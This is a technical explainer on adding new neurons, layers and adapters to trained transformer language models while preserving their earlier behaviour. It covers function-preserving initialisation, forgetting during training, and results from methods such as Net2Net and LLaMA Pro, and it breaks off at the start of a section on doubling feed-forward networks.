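# Adding new components to a trained neural network while keeping its prior behaviour

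## What it means to extend a trained network and keep its behaviour

A neural network turns an input into a prediction in stages, using a large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Extending a trained network means adding new weights, in the form of extra neurons, a new layer or a separate module, for example, and training them for something the network could not do before. Engineers usually want the network to keep doing what it already did. A language model that learns Korean should not get worse at English, and a model that refuses to help with weapons should still refuse after it learns to summarise medical records.

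The trained network, before anyone adds to it, is the base model. Any new trainable component that engineers attach to it is a graft.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Every later layer can read that result unless a layer in between cancels it.

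A layer has two parts. In a slightly simplified version of the definition that Gesmundo and Maile (2023) give in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, it computes

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h')).$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the token's stream.

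The feed-forward network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. A first matrix, the up-projection, turns the token's vector into one typically four times as long, whose entries are the layer's neurons. A simple nonlinear function follows, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix, the down-projection, then reduces the result to $d$ numbers again.

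Normalisation (Norm) rescales the vector before either part reads it. The common variant divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned factor $g_j$:

$$\text{Norm}(x)_j = \frac{g_j\,x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that because every part only adds, the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus everything the parts have added. One more matrix converts that final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. This additive design makes it easy to graft on a new component, which only has to add one more term to the sum.

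### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The older way to teach a trained model something new is fine-tuning, which trains its existing weights further on a new and usually much smaller dataset. Each step adjusts the weights to predict the new data better. The training objective doesn't include the old data, even though the model uses the same weights for both, so fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

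*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment that first drew attention to the problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by fifteen trials. French attributes the loss to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. He adds that forgetting can be less complete than it looks, since some networks that failed every old item relearned them very quickly, though later work found that this does not always happen.

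Large language models still forget when they are fine-tuned. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google, on translation and on a reasoning task with a rigid answer format. Its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell almost to zero. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing would score about half, and a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form more than that it had lost the knowledge. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) gives further evidence for this, since most of the loss it reports was in tests where the model has to write out an answer, including tests of instruction-following, code, mathematics and safety, while multiple-choice scores held comparatively steady.

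The same work found that the catastrophic drop occurs at larger learning rates (the size of each training step), and that well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Adila and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-3}$, whereas Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used $10^{-5}$ in an experiment where they wanted to keep forgetting low. The collapse of the fine-tuned Gemma is therefore probably one of the worse outcomes of fine-tuning, and outperforming it doesn't show that a graft outperforms careful fine-tuning.

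### Why developers extend a model instead of retraining it

A developer with a large model and a modest new task may therefore not need to add components. The case for adding them is stronger when the model has no spare capacity, because new weights can, at least in principle, provide more. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly to use up its capacity, and then tried to teach it Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter had spare capacity and learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

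The usual alternative is to train a larger model from scratch on the old and new data together. Gesmundo and Maile note that this scales badly because a larger model also needs more data, so the computation grows with roughly the square of the model's size.

Many developers could not repeat the original training even with the money, because they do not have the data. Few publishers of open models release their training text, and the corpora are enormous. Without this data, developers also cannot use replay, which reduces forgetting by mixing old training data into the new. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy for forgetting and adds that the pretraining data is rarely available for modern models.

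Users have also fitted their prompts and software to the existing model's behaviour, and its developer has tested it for dangerous outputs. Retraining produces a different model, to which none of those test results strictly apply. Fine-tuning can have the same effect less obviously, since, as Marek and colleagues point out, forgetting can affect safety and alignment behaviour as well as task accuracy. An extension that left the old behaviour unchanged would let the developer keep relying on much of that earlier work.

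### Three claims about preservation

"Preserves the original model" can mean at least three things. An extension is function-preserving if the extended model gives the same output as the base model for every input before the new components are trained. Retention is how much of the base model's behaviour remains after that training. Removability is whether switching off or deleting the new components restores the base model exactly.

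Suppose that a developer takes an English-language model and freezes it, that is, excludes its weights from training so that their values stay fixed. After layer $k$ she attaches a small module $g$, so that the stream $h_k$ becomes

$$h_k + g(h_k),$$

and she sets the module's starting weights so that $g$ outputs zero. On day one the model behaves exactly as it did before. She then trains $g$ on Korean for a week. The module now adds something to the stream when the input is Korean and, since nothing confines it to Korean, when the input is English too. Some English answers change. If she deletes $g$, the old weights remain in their old arrangement, and every output is again what it was on day one.

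The three claims require different evidence. Algebra can prove that the extended network matches the original on every input when the components are first added. Knowing which weights training changed is enough to tell whether removing the components would restore the original network. To find out whether the extended network retains its earlier behaviour after training, researchers have to run it on the old tasks.

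In practice, a method can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying all of them. Adding a module with random starting weights to a frozen model changes the output immediately, but deleting the module restores the original behaviour. G-Train, a method from Adila and colleagues, starts out mathematically identical to the base model but then trains some of the original weights along with the new ones, so removing the new ones afterwards does not restore the base model. A developer can keep a copy of the old weights, but being able to restore the base model from a backup is not a property of the extended model. Full fine-tuning with replay can score well on retention even though it adds no component that could be removed.

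Descriptions of new methods often fail to distinguish between matching the original network's behaviour at the start and preserving its capabilities after training. The abstract of *Grow, Don't Overwrite* moves from the first claim to the second. A short proof guarantees identical behaviour at the start for every input, but the claim of performance "without any degradation of the model's original capabilities" rests on measurements of Gemma models with one and four billion parameters, using WinoGrande alone to represent all their prior abilities.

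### Why freezing the old weights is not enough

Freezing a trained network's weights while grafting on a new component preserves those weights, but may not preserve the network's behaviour. A frozen layer is a fixed function of its input, and the graft changes that input. A common account of grafting nevertheless says that the frozen base keeps the old knowledge safe. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes LoRA in this way. LoRA is a small trainable module, or adapter, that adds a low-rank matrix (one with few independent directions, and so few numbers to train) to an existing weight matrix.

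A frozen neuron's output can change when a new component changes its input. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs zero at $x = 0.9$. If a component added earlier in the network raises $x$ by 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.2, although its weights are the same. In a transformer, this can happen everywhere downstream of the new component. Contributions to the residual stream are additive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states the standard view that this lets any component's output influence any later component, including those many layers away. Attention then carries the change to later tokens.

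A new component can affect the old layers even if it writes only in directions they ignore. Normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so a large addition in an unused direction shrinks all the other entries that the next layer reads.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, extended Llama-3.2-1B with LLaMA Pro, a method that inserts new trainable layers between frozen ones, and trained the new layers on Korean text. They compared the model's final hidden vectors during training with those from before it. Around step 1,000 the similarity dropped abruptly and recovered only with difficulty, while the model's predictions of English text got worse.

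Their own method widens the residual stream instead, and it shows how much more than freezing one has to impose. Let $X$ be the old part of the stream, $X^{up}$ the new part and $W$ an old weight matrix. Widening adds three blocks of new weights around $W$, and the enlarged matrix gives two results:

$$\text{old part} = WX + W^{12}X^{up}, \qquad \text{new part} = W^{21}X + W^{22}X^{up}.$$

If $W^{12}$ is kept at zero throughout training, the new part can read from the old part but not write to it, so the old part of the stream keeps its original values. When Lee and colleagues let $W^{12}$ train, the old representations drifted, and English results deteriorated more steeply as they did this in more of the lower layers. Even with $W^{12}$ held at zero, the model's output can still change, because its final scores are the sum of a score from the old part and a score from the new. The abstract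 describes adding capacity "without perturbing the base model's original functionality", which is true of the old computation inside the network but not necessarily of the output a user sees.

Results with LoRA are less clear-cut, but they also count against relying on a frozen base to preserve prior behaviour. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on general web text and adapted it to mathematics, using the same small learning rate for every method. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, though it might have done better with a learning rate chosen for it. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports the same ordering in an applied setting. Across five tests outside the training topic, full fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 1.9 points with a smaller training set and 4.7 with a larger one, while LoRA lowered them by 6.0.

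A model whose original weights are frozen can also retain its earlier performance well. When Adila and colleagues widened the feed-forward networks of Gemma3-1B with copies of its own neurons and trained only the copies, WinoGrande accuracy stayed within about two points of its starting level. When they instead added zero-initialised layers, accuracy fell sharply as the number of added layers grew. The original weights were frozen in both cases, and neither method changed the model's outputs before training, so the difference must lie in what the new components are made of, where they sit and how training changes them.

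### The problem in formal terms

Adila and colleagues state the aim as a constrained optimisation. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model, $\theta$ for those of the extended one, $L_{\text{new}}$ for the average error on the new task and $L_{\text{old}}$ for the average error on the data the base model learned from:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0).$$

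When the base is frozen, training changes only the graft's parameters in $\theta$. A function-preserving graft satisfies the constraint at the start, because the extended network has the same loss on the old task as the original network. Ordinary training on the new task does not enforce the constraint, so later updates can violate it.

The constraint is also weaker than it looks. It concerns an average, so the extended model may fail on inputs that the base model handled correctly, provided that it improves on others. Marek and colleagues use a stricter notion and count any change in the model's outputs on prior data as forgetting. They turn it into a penalty and minimise

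$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{extended}),$$

where the second term measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities have moved from the old ones on text of the old kind, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

Both versions require the original data, which the developer usually lacks. For training, Marek and colleagues used the base model to generate a substitute. Given only a start-of-text marker, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages that resemble pretraining text, and a penalty computed on those passages almost eliminated forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a hardware description language. For measurement, researchers replace $L_{\text{old}}$ with the score on a proxy test. Marek and colleagues used the average score on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. One of these, MMLU, is among the tests that *Tune for Retention,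 Not Just Gain* found comparatively insensitive to forgetting.

### Where a graft can go

Engineers can add new weights to a trained network in four places. They can expand a layer by adding neurons to the feed-forward network, adding attention heads, or lengthening the residual vector. They can also insert new layers between existing ones. Gesmundo and Maile give six function-preserving recipes covering these two approaches. A third option is to attach separate modules, such as LoRA adapters, beside the network and leave the original weights unchanged. The fourth place exists only in models that have several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in a layer, and a small network, called a router, that chooses which experts process each token. Engineers can add another expert there, but the router then has to learn when to use it, and any token it sends to the new expert may be one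 that an old expert would have handled.

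## Attaching new weights without changing the output

Engineers add a component without changing the network's output by choosing the component's starting weights and, in some cases, rescaling old weights to compensate. They usually either copy existing neurons and split each neuron's influence among its copies, or add neurons that initially have no effect on the output.

A very small network can show both methods. It has one input $x$, two neurons and one output $y$. The neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and each sets negative numbers to zero:

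$$y = 0.5\max(0, x) - 0.25\max(0, 3x).$$

For $x = 2$, the neurons output 2 and 6, so $y = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. For $x = 1$, the same calculation gives $y = -0.25$.

### Copying existing neurons

The copying method comes from Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*. Researchers often trained a series of image classifiers from scratch, each a variation on the last, and Chen and colleagues wanted each new network to start from what the previous one had learned. To widen a layer, they pick existing neurons at random and copy them along with their incoming weights. A copy always outputs the same number as its original, so the next layer would count that neuron twice if both kept their full outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the outgoing weights by the number of copies. If a neuron has incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, and the widened layer contains it $c$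 times, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{v}{c}\,\sigma(w \cdot x) + \dots + \frac{v}{c}\,\sigma(w \cdot x)}_{c \text{ times}} = v\,\sigma(w \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinear function. This holds for every input. In the small network, copying the second neuron gives two neurons with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight −0.125. For $x = 2$ each contributes −0.75, and $y$ is still −0.5.

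The copies have to stay consistent with their originals through the rest of the network. For example, if a normalisation step multiplies each neuron's output by its own learned factor, a copy needs both the weights and the factor of its original.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Inception, an image classifier. They trained a narrow version in which most layers had about 30% of the usual parameters, then widened it to the standard size and continued training. The widened network learned faster than one widened with random weights, and its final accuracy matched that of a standard network trained from scratch. However, they used the same image dataset before and after widening, so the result does not show how well copying protects an old task when the new data are different.

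In a transformer, engineers have to copy attention heads whole. A head passes its query-key comparisons through a nonlinear function, so halving a copied query or key would change which tokens the head attends to. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) leaves the copied query, key and value weights unchanged and divides only the copies' weights in the output projection, the matrix that converts the heads' results into an addition to the residual stream.

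### Adding neurons that have no influence yet

An engineer can also give a new neuron arbitrary incoming weights $u$ and an outgoing weight of zero:

$$y_{\text{extended}} = y + 0 \cdot \sigma(u \cdot x) = y.$$

Suppose that the small network gains a third neuron with incoming weight 4. For $x = 2$ this neuron outputs 8, which the network multiplies by zero, so $y$ stays at −0.5. Methods that attach separate modules use the same principle. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) points out that both LoRA and ControlNet, an add-on for image generators, start with a zero output.

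A less common variant avoids zero weights. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, adds new neurons in pairs that have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. For example, if both neurons have incoming weight 4 and their outgoing weights are 0.3 and −0.3, then for $x = 2$ one neuron adds 2.4 to the output and the other subtracts 2.4. The contributions cancel for every input because both neurons always output the same number.

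### Gates that start at zero

A gate is a learned multiplier on a graft's output. If $h$ is the residual stream and $g$ is a new module, a gated graft computes

$$h + \tanh(a)\,g(h),$$

where $a$ is a single trainable number. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\tanh(0) = 0$. With $a = 0$, the extended model therefore matches the base model whatever weights $g$ contains, so an engineer can start from a module that already does something useful, such as a copy of an existing layer.

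Training then increases the module's contribution gradually. At $a = 0.1$, the stream receives about a tenth of the module's output. It can never receive more than the full output, although training may also make $g(h)$ itself larger. If the base is frozen, setting $a$ back to zero removes the module's effect exactly.

The gate has to come last in the module. A normalisation step after it would cancel the scaling, and the module's output would be added at close to full strength as soon as $a$ moved away from zero.

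### Six ways to enlarge a transformer

Gesmundo and Maile work out which new weights have to start at zero for each way of enlarging a transformer. In their notation a vector multiplies a matrix from the left, so each row of the down-projection holds one neuron's outgoing weights. In the table, $m$ is the number of entries in a key or query, $d$ is the length of the residual stream, and a hat marks the enlarged size.

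| What grows | New weights that start at zero | Old weights to rescale |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward width | New rows of the down-projection | None |
| Number of heads | New rows of the output projection | None |
| Size of each head's values | New rows in each head's part of the output projection | None |
| Size of keys and queries | New columns of the key matrix | Key matrix, times $\sqrt{\hat m/m}$ |
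| Length of the residual stream | New entries of the token and position vectors; new columns of the output projection and the down-projection, with its bias | Normalisation gains, times $\sqrt{d/\hat d}$ |
| Number of layers | The new layer's output projection and down-projection, with its bias | None |

The first three expansions all set the new parts' outgoing weights to zero. A new head computes its result as any head does, and the output projection multiplies that result by zero. Longer value vectors work the same way. The attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so the old entries of each head's result don't change, and the output projection multiplies the new entries by rows of zeros.

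Longer keys and queries need a correction. A head compares a query $q$ with a key $k$ by multiplying them entry by entry, summing the products and dividing by $\sqrt m$. The enlarged head divides by $\sqrt{\hat m}$ instead, which would shrink every comparison. Multiplying the old key weights by $\sqrt{\hat m/m}$ cancels the change, and zeros in the new key entries remove the extra products:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat m}}\left(q \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\hat m}{m}}\,k + q_{\text{new}} \cdot 0\right) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt m}.$$

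Doubling a head's query and key size from 64 to 128 without the correction would reduce every attention score to 71% of its former value, so the head would spread its attention more evenly across the tokens.

Lengthening the residual stream with zeros changes the result of normalisation, because the normalisation step averages the squares over more entries and so divides by a smaller number. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has a root mean square of $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$, and dividing by it gives $(0.85, 1.13)$. Adding two zeros lowers the root mean square to $\sqrt{25/4} = 2.5$, so the first two entries become 1.2 and 1.6. Multiplying the gains by $\sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.71$ brings these entries back to 0.85 and 1.13.

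Gesmundo and Maile give conflicting conditions for this expansion. Their summary table requires the new normalisation gains to be zero and does not mention the new token-vector entries, whereas their theorem requires those entries to be zero and lets the new gains take any value. The theorem gives the right condition, because nonzero new entries would enter the mean square and rescale all the old entries, even if the new gains were zero.

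LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries, which padding with zeros would change. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) instead pads the vector with the average of its existing entries. This keeps the average the same, so the padded entries become zero when LayerNorm subtracts it. The old gains need the same factor of $\sqrt{d/\hat d}$. According to the paper, an earlier attempt to apply Net2Net to transformers was inexact because of LayerNorm.

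A new layer is the simplest case, because a layer adds its results to the stream. If the last matrix in each of the layer's two parts is zero, the stream passes through unchanged. *LLAMA PRO* (2024) starts its inserted layers this way. Networks without a residual stream are harder to deepen. Chen and colleagues had to make the new layer copy its input, which requires a nonlinear function that changes nothing when applied a second time. Setting negative numbers to zero has this property, but the sigmoid, a common alternative, does not. Chen and colleagues also had to run data through the network first to find settings that would undo its normalisation, which used statistics of the training data at each layer.

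Engineers can combine these expansions and apply most of them to a single layer. Only widening the residual stream requires changes across the whole network.

Combining expansions makes it easier to meet one condition for preserving the output while missing another. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) adds heads to an image model by copying the query, key and value weights of an existing head and setting the new rows of the output projection to zero, so the new head contributes nothing at first. But the same step also lengthens the model's internal vectors with copies of their first 64 entries. Unless the vectors had only 64 entries, this generally changes the mean and variance that LayerNorm uses, so setting the new rows to zero does not by itself preserve the network's output.

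### The first training step

In the earlier small network, we can freeze the two old neurons and train the third, which has incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 0. Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. In this example, the training input is $x = 2$, the error rises by 1 for each unit increase in $y$, and the learning rate is 0.01.

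The gradient of the outgoing weight is the output gradient times the neuron's output, $1 \times 8 = 8$. The weight therefore moves from 0 to $-0.01 \times 8 = -0.08$, and the output for the training input becomes

$$-0.5 + 8 \times (-0.08) = -1.14.$$

The output for $x = 1$ also changes, although the network did not train on that input and both old neurons still have their original weights. The new neuron outputs 4 for this input, so $y$ goes from −0.25 to $-0.25 + 4 \times (-0.08) = -0.57$.

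How far the change spreads depends on which inputs activate the new neuron. With a bias of −6, the neuron computes $\max(0, 4x - 6)$, which is 2 for $x = 2$ and 0 for $x = 1$. The same training step moves its outgoing weight to −0.02 and the network's output for the trained input, $x = 2$, to −0.54, while the output for $x = 1$ stays at −0.25. Both versions of the neuron are function-preserving when the engineer adds them, but only this one keeps the output for $x = 1$ unchanged after the training step. In a large network, old and new inputs are rarely this easy to separate.

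### Why a new component may fail to learn

The incoming weight of the third neuron stays at 4 during the first step because its gradient, the output gradient times the outgoing weight times the input, is $1 \times 0 \times 2 = 0$. The same step moves the outgoing weight to −0.08. If the output gradient is still 1 in the second step, the incoming weight gets a gradient of −0.16 and rises to 4.0016. Zero outgoing weights therefore delay learning in the incoming weights by a single step, while other starting weights can block it permanently.

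If the incoming weight were zero too, the neuron would output zero, so the outgoing weight would have no gradient. The incoming weight would have none either, because its gradient contains the outgoing weight. Neither could ever move. The same happens with two successive zero matrices. If a path computes $BAx$ and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output, the gradients are

$$\nabla_B = \delta\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = B^\top \delta\, x^\top.$$

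If only $B$ starts at zero, the first update changes $B$, and $A$ begins to train once $B$ is nonzero. Neither would train if both started at zero, because both gradients would be zero. This is why the expansion of keys and queries sets the new key entries to zero but lets the new query entries start at any value.

The same rule applies to gates. At $a = 0$ the gate's own gradient depends on the module's output, so the gate can move as long as that output isn't zero. The module's weights get no gradient until the gate has moved. If the gate and the module's last matrix both start at zero, neither gets a gradient and the new module never learns.

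*Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) compared several ways to initialise inserted layers. Layers made entirely of zeros could not train. Copies of existing layers with only the last linear part set to zero learned as fast as ordinary copies, without the sudden rise in error that ordinary copies caused. Layers with the normalisation gain set to zero also preserved the output but trained poorly.

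*LLAMA PRO* gives an algebraic reason for avoiding zero gains in LLaMA-type models. Their feed-forward networks multiply two quantities computed from the normalised vector, and both are zero when the gain is zero. A small change in the gain then changes their product only to second order, so the gain's gradient is zero and the feed-forward part of the new layer never starts to learn. The attention part can still learn, because its values are directly proportional to the gain.

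Copied neurons have a different problem, which is that training keeps them identical. In the small network, the two copies of the second neuron have the same incoming weight, 3, and the same outgoing weight, −0.125. In a training step with $x = 2$, both incoming weights get a gradient of $1 \times (-0.125) \times 2 = -0.25$, and both outgoing weights get a gradient of 6. The copies therefore still match after this step and every later one, so the extra weights don't let the layer compute anything that the narrower layer couldn't.

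*SPARKLING* (2026) calls this a "symmetry lock". In its experiments, copying preserved the output exactly but did consistently worse than other starting points that kept the signals at the same scale. Networks widened by copying recovered more slowly and ended with a higher error. Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) meant to make updates less correlated, did not break the lock. But once the symmetry was broken, copying became the best starting point.

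Chen and colleagues add a little random noise to the copies unless the training already has a source of randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. The noise means that the widened network only approximately matches the original. Wang and colleagues break the symmetry without changing the output by dividing the outgoing weight unequally, for example into −0.2 and −0.05 instead of −0.125 twice. The total is still −0.25, but the incoming weights now get gradients of −0.4 and −0.1, so the copies become different during training. With this and related methods, they report reaching the performance of models trained from scratch with 56.7% less computation for image transformers and 33.2% less for BERT, an early language model.

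Freezing the original neuron can also break the symmetry. If only the copy trains, as when Adila and colleagues widened Gemma, the two neurons differ after one step. Two trainable copies would stay identical if their outgoing weights were equal. The neurons in Painter's pairs have opposite, nonzero outgoing weights, so their incoming weights start learning at once and in opposite directions. Painter reports that image classifiers widened this way learned more varied filters than those widened with copying or zero weights, although reviewers questioned how well the tested networks performed.

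Keeping the output exactly the same at the start therefore does not determine which method trains best. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) compared staying close to the copied solution with moving away from it quickly in language models, and found that neither was better in general. Which did better depended on the training regime and on how much trial training came before the comparison. The paper also cites earlier work in which a short period of training predicted the better method more reliably than measurements taken at expansion.

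### Growth that changes the output

Some methods accept a change in the output and rely on further training to correct it. The simplest is to copy a whole layer, including its output matrices, and insert the copy next to the original. A layer that computes $h + f(h)$ then runs twice. If $f(h) = 0.1h$, the original layer multiplies $h$ by 1.1, and the pair multiplies it by 1.21.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) grew language models this way in *ELLE* as data from new domains arrived. They also widened the layers by copying neurons and adding noise. They call the procedure "function preserved model expansion" but acknowledge that it does not preserve the function exactly and lowers performance. A copied layer did the least damage when placed right next to its original, because other positions disturb the order in which the layers process the text.

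To repair the loss, Qin and colleagues trained each enlarged model for 5,000 steps on stored samples from earlier domains, then for 20,000 steps on nine parts new data to one part old. A fifth of the training steps in each round after the first were therefore spent recovering what the expansion had disturbed.

Qin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After training on five domains, a BERT-type model that had grown from 30 to 125 million parameters had an average perplexity of 4.06, compared with 6.39 for a model trained for the same time with replay alone. Its perplexity on earlier domains had risen by 0.44, compared with 3.16 for the replay-only model. But the method combined growth, replay, the recovery phase and learned markers for each domain, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from how the new weights were attached.

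Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, built a 48-layer model from two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. They removed the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, then joined the copies. The stream passes through layers 1 to 24 and then through layers 9 to 32. At the join, layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, which never happened in the original training. Kim and colleagues removed the sixteen layers to reduce this mismatch, because joining two full copies would have passed the output of layer 32 to layer 1.

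The joined model performed worse than Mistral at first but recovered quickly with continued pretraining. It eventually averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B, and scored higher on all six. More than half of the gain in the average came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5.

These results show that inexact growth can produce a better model, though higher average scores can still hide new failures. The initial drop may matter little to a developer who plans a long pretraining run anyway. A developer who wants to keep relying on earlier tests has less basis for doing so, because the extended model never matches the model that was tested.

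### Rounding and quantisation

The proofs treat weights as exact numbers, but computers round them. Dividing a weight by two normally causes no rounding error, but dividing by three usually does. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, one third becomes about 0.33398. Three copies of a neuron whose outgoing weight was 1 would therefore have outgoing weights that sum to about 1.002. The square-root factors for keys and normalisation gains also need rounding.

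Even a new component with zero outgoing weights can change the last digits of an output. Adding zero is exact, but the software may add the old terms in a different order when the matrix is larger, which can change the rounding error.

The normalisation formula in the proof also leaves out a detail of real models. LLaMA models add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root, which prevents division by zero. If $s$ is the mean square of the old entries, the lengthened and rescaled stream has

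$$\frac{\sqrt{d/\hat d}}{\sqrt{(d/\hat d)\,s + \epsilon}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s + (\hat d/d)\,\epsilon}},$$

where the original had $1/\sqrt{s + \epsilon}$. The difference is negligible unless the vector is very small, and an engineer can remove it by multiplying $\epsilon$ by $d/\hat d$.

Quantisation can cause larger differences. It stores numbers on a coarse grid to save memory and time, and in a common scheme the largest number in a group sets the grid's spacing for the whole group. Suppose the small network rounds its neurons' outputs to a grid with seven steps between zero and the largest output. For $x = 2$ the old neurons output 2 and 6, so the spacing is 6/7. The 2 becomes 1.71, and $y$ is −0.64 instead of −0.5. After the engineer adds the third neuron, whose output is 8, the spacing is 8/7. The 2 becomes 2.29, the 6 becomes 5.71, and $y$ is −0.29. The new neuron changes how the network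 rounds the old neurons' outputs, so it changes the result even though its outgoing weight is zero. The effect is smaller in 8-bit formats, which have a much finer grid.

Small rounding differences rarely matter for a single score, but they can change generated text. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can reverse their order, and all the later text depends on which token is picked. To check an attachment, an engineer can run the base and extended models on the same inputs before training and compare their scores directly. Using high precision and turning quantisation off makes it easier to tell a rounding difference from a mistake in the construction.

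## Adding width and layers inside the network

A new component that doesn't change the model's output when it is added can still change the model's behaviour as soon as training starts. How far the change spreads depends partly on where the new weights are and which of the old layers receive their output. *LLAMA PRO* inserts whole layers between the old ones. Adila and colleagues double the width of the feed-forward networks, and Lee and colleagues widen the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. All three freeze the original weights in their main experiments, but they report very different amounts of forgetting.

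### Inserting layers between frozen ones

*LLAMA PRO* starts with LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers. It divides these into eight groups of four, copies the last layer of each group and places the copy directly after the original. The extended model, LLaMA Pro, has 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. The two matrices through which each copy writes to the residual stream are set to zero, so before further training the model gives the same output as LLaMA2-7B. Each copy keeps its other weights, so it already computes features of the text and lacks only the output weights to use them.

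The researchers trained the eight new layers, about one billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of Python code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%. The average of five general tests, which cover school science, common sense, academic knowledge and popular misconceptions, rose from 58.3 to 58.6. CodeLLaMA-7B, a programming model built from the same base, averages 46.7 on these tests, but its developers trained all its weights on 500 billion tokens, so inserting layers may not account for the whole gap.

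Finer measurements show that the model did change. On two versions of LAMBADA, a set of English passages, perplexity rose from 3.39 to 3.46 and from 4.13 to 4.30. The researchers also had LLaMA Pro answer general questions and checked how LLaMA2-7B ranked each token of the answers. It ranked 92.6% of them first, 6.8% second or third, and 0.7% lower. Many of the tokens it did not rank first were line breaks, articles and digits, which may not affect the meaning, but a long answer from LLaMA Pro will rarely match LLaMA2-7B's word for word.

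Forgetting was clearer when the researchers repeated the procedure with English legal text. With eight new layers, the average score on the general tests was 56.7, 1.6 points below LLaMA2-7B, and the MMLU score fell from 46.9 to 41.7. Full fine-tuning did worse than the eight-layer model both on the general tests (55.0) and on a legal test of spotting unfair terms of service (70.6%, compared with 75.1%). The paper says that all its expanded models effectively preserve the base model's general abilities, which overstates the result, given the five-point loss on MMLU.

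In the legal experiment, the number of new layers made little difference to retention. The general average stayed between 55.9 and 56.7 with one to 32 new layers. Their position mattered much more. With all eight new layers at the bottom, the general average fell to 29.4 and the legal score to 0.8%. With all eight at the top, the general average was 56.2 and the legal score was 61.0%. Both arrangements preserved the network's function at the start and kept the old layers frozen. New layers at the bottom change the input of every old layer, while new layers at the top change none. This difference can't fully explain the results, because evenly spread layers also change the inputs of some old layers, yet they retained about as much as layers stacked at the top and learned more.

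Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) obtained slightly worse retention from the same method in *Llama SLayer 8B*. They trained their own LLaMA Pro on 30 billion tokens of code and mathematics, after which HumanEval rose from 12.8% to 21.0% and the average on the five general tests fell by 0.6 points. In a run on 5 billion tokens, that average fell by 1.5 points. The longer run therefore showed less forgetting, which is consistent with an early disturbance that later training partly repairs, but two runs are too few to establish a trend.

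Chen, Tan and colleagues argue that new layers belong in the first half of the network. In their shorter runs, placing eight layers there instead of in the second half raised the HumanEval score from 16.7% to 19.5%, or about five more problems out of 164. The general average was 57.2 in both cases, so the comparison is not evidence that early layers improve retention. Their final model also drops two of the old layers at the end of the network and retrains the last one. It therefore doesn't start from the base model's output, and deleting the new layers would not restore that output.

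### Doubling the feed-forward networks

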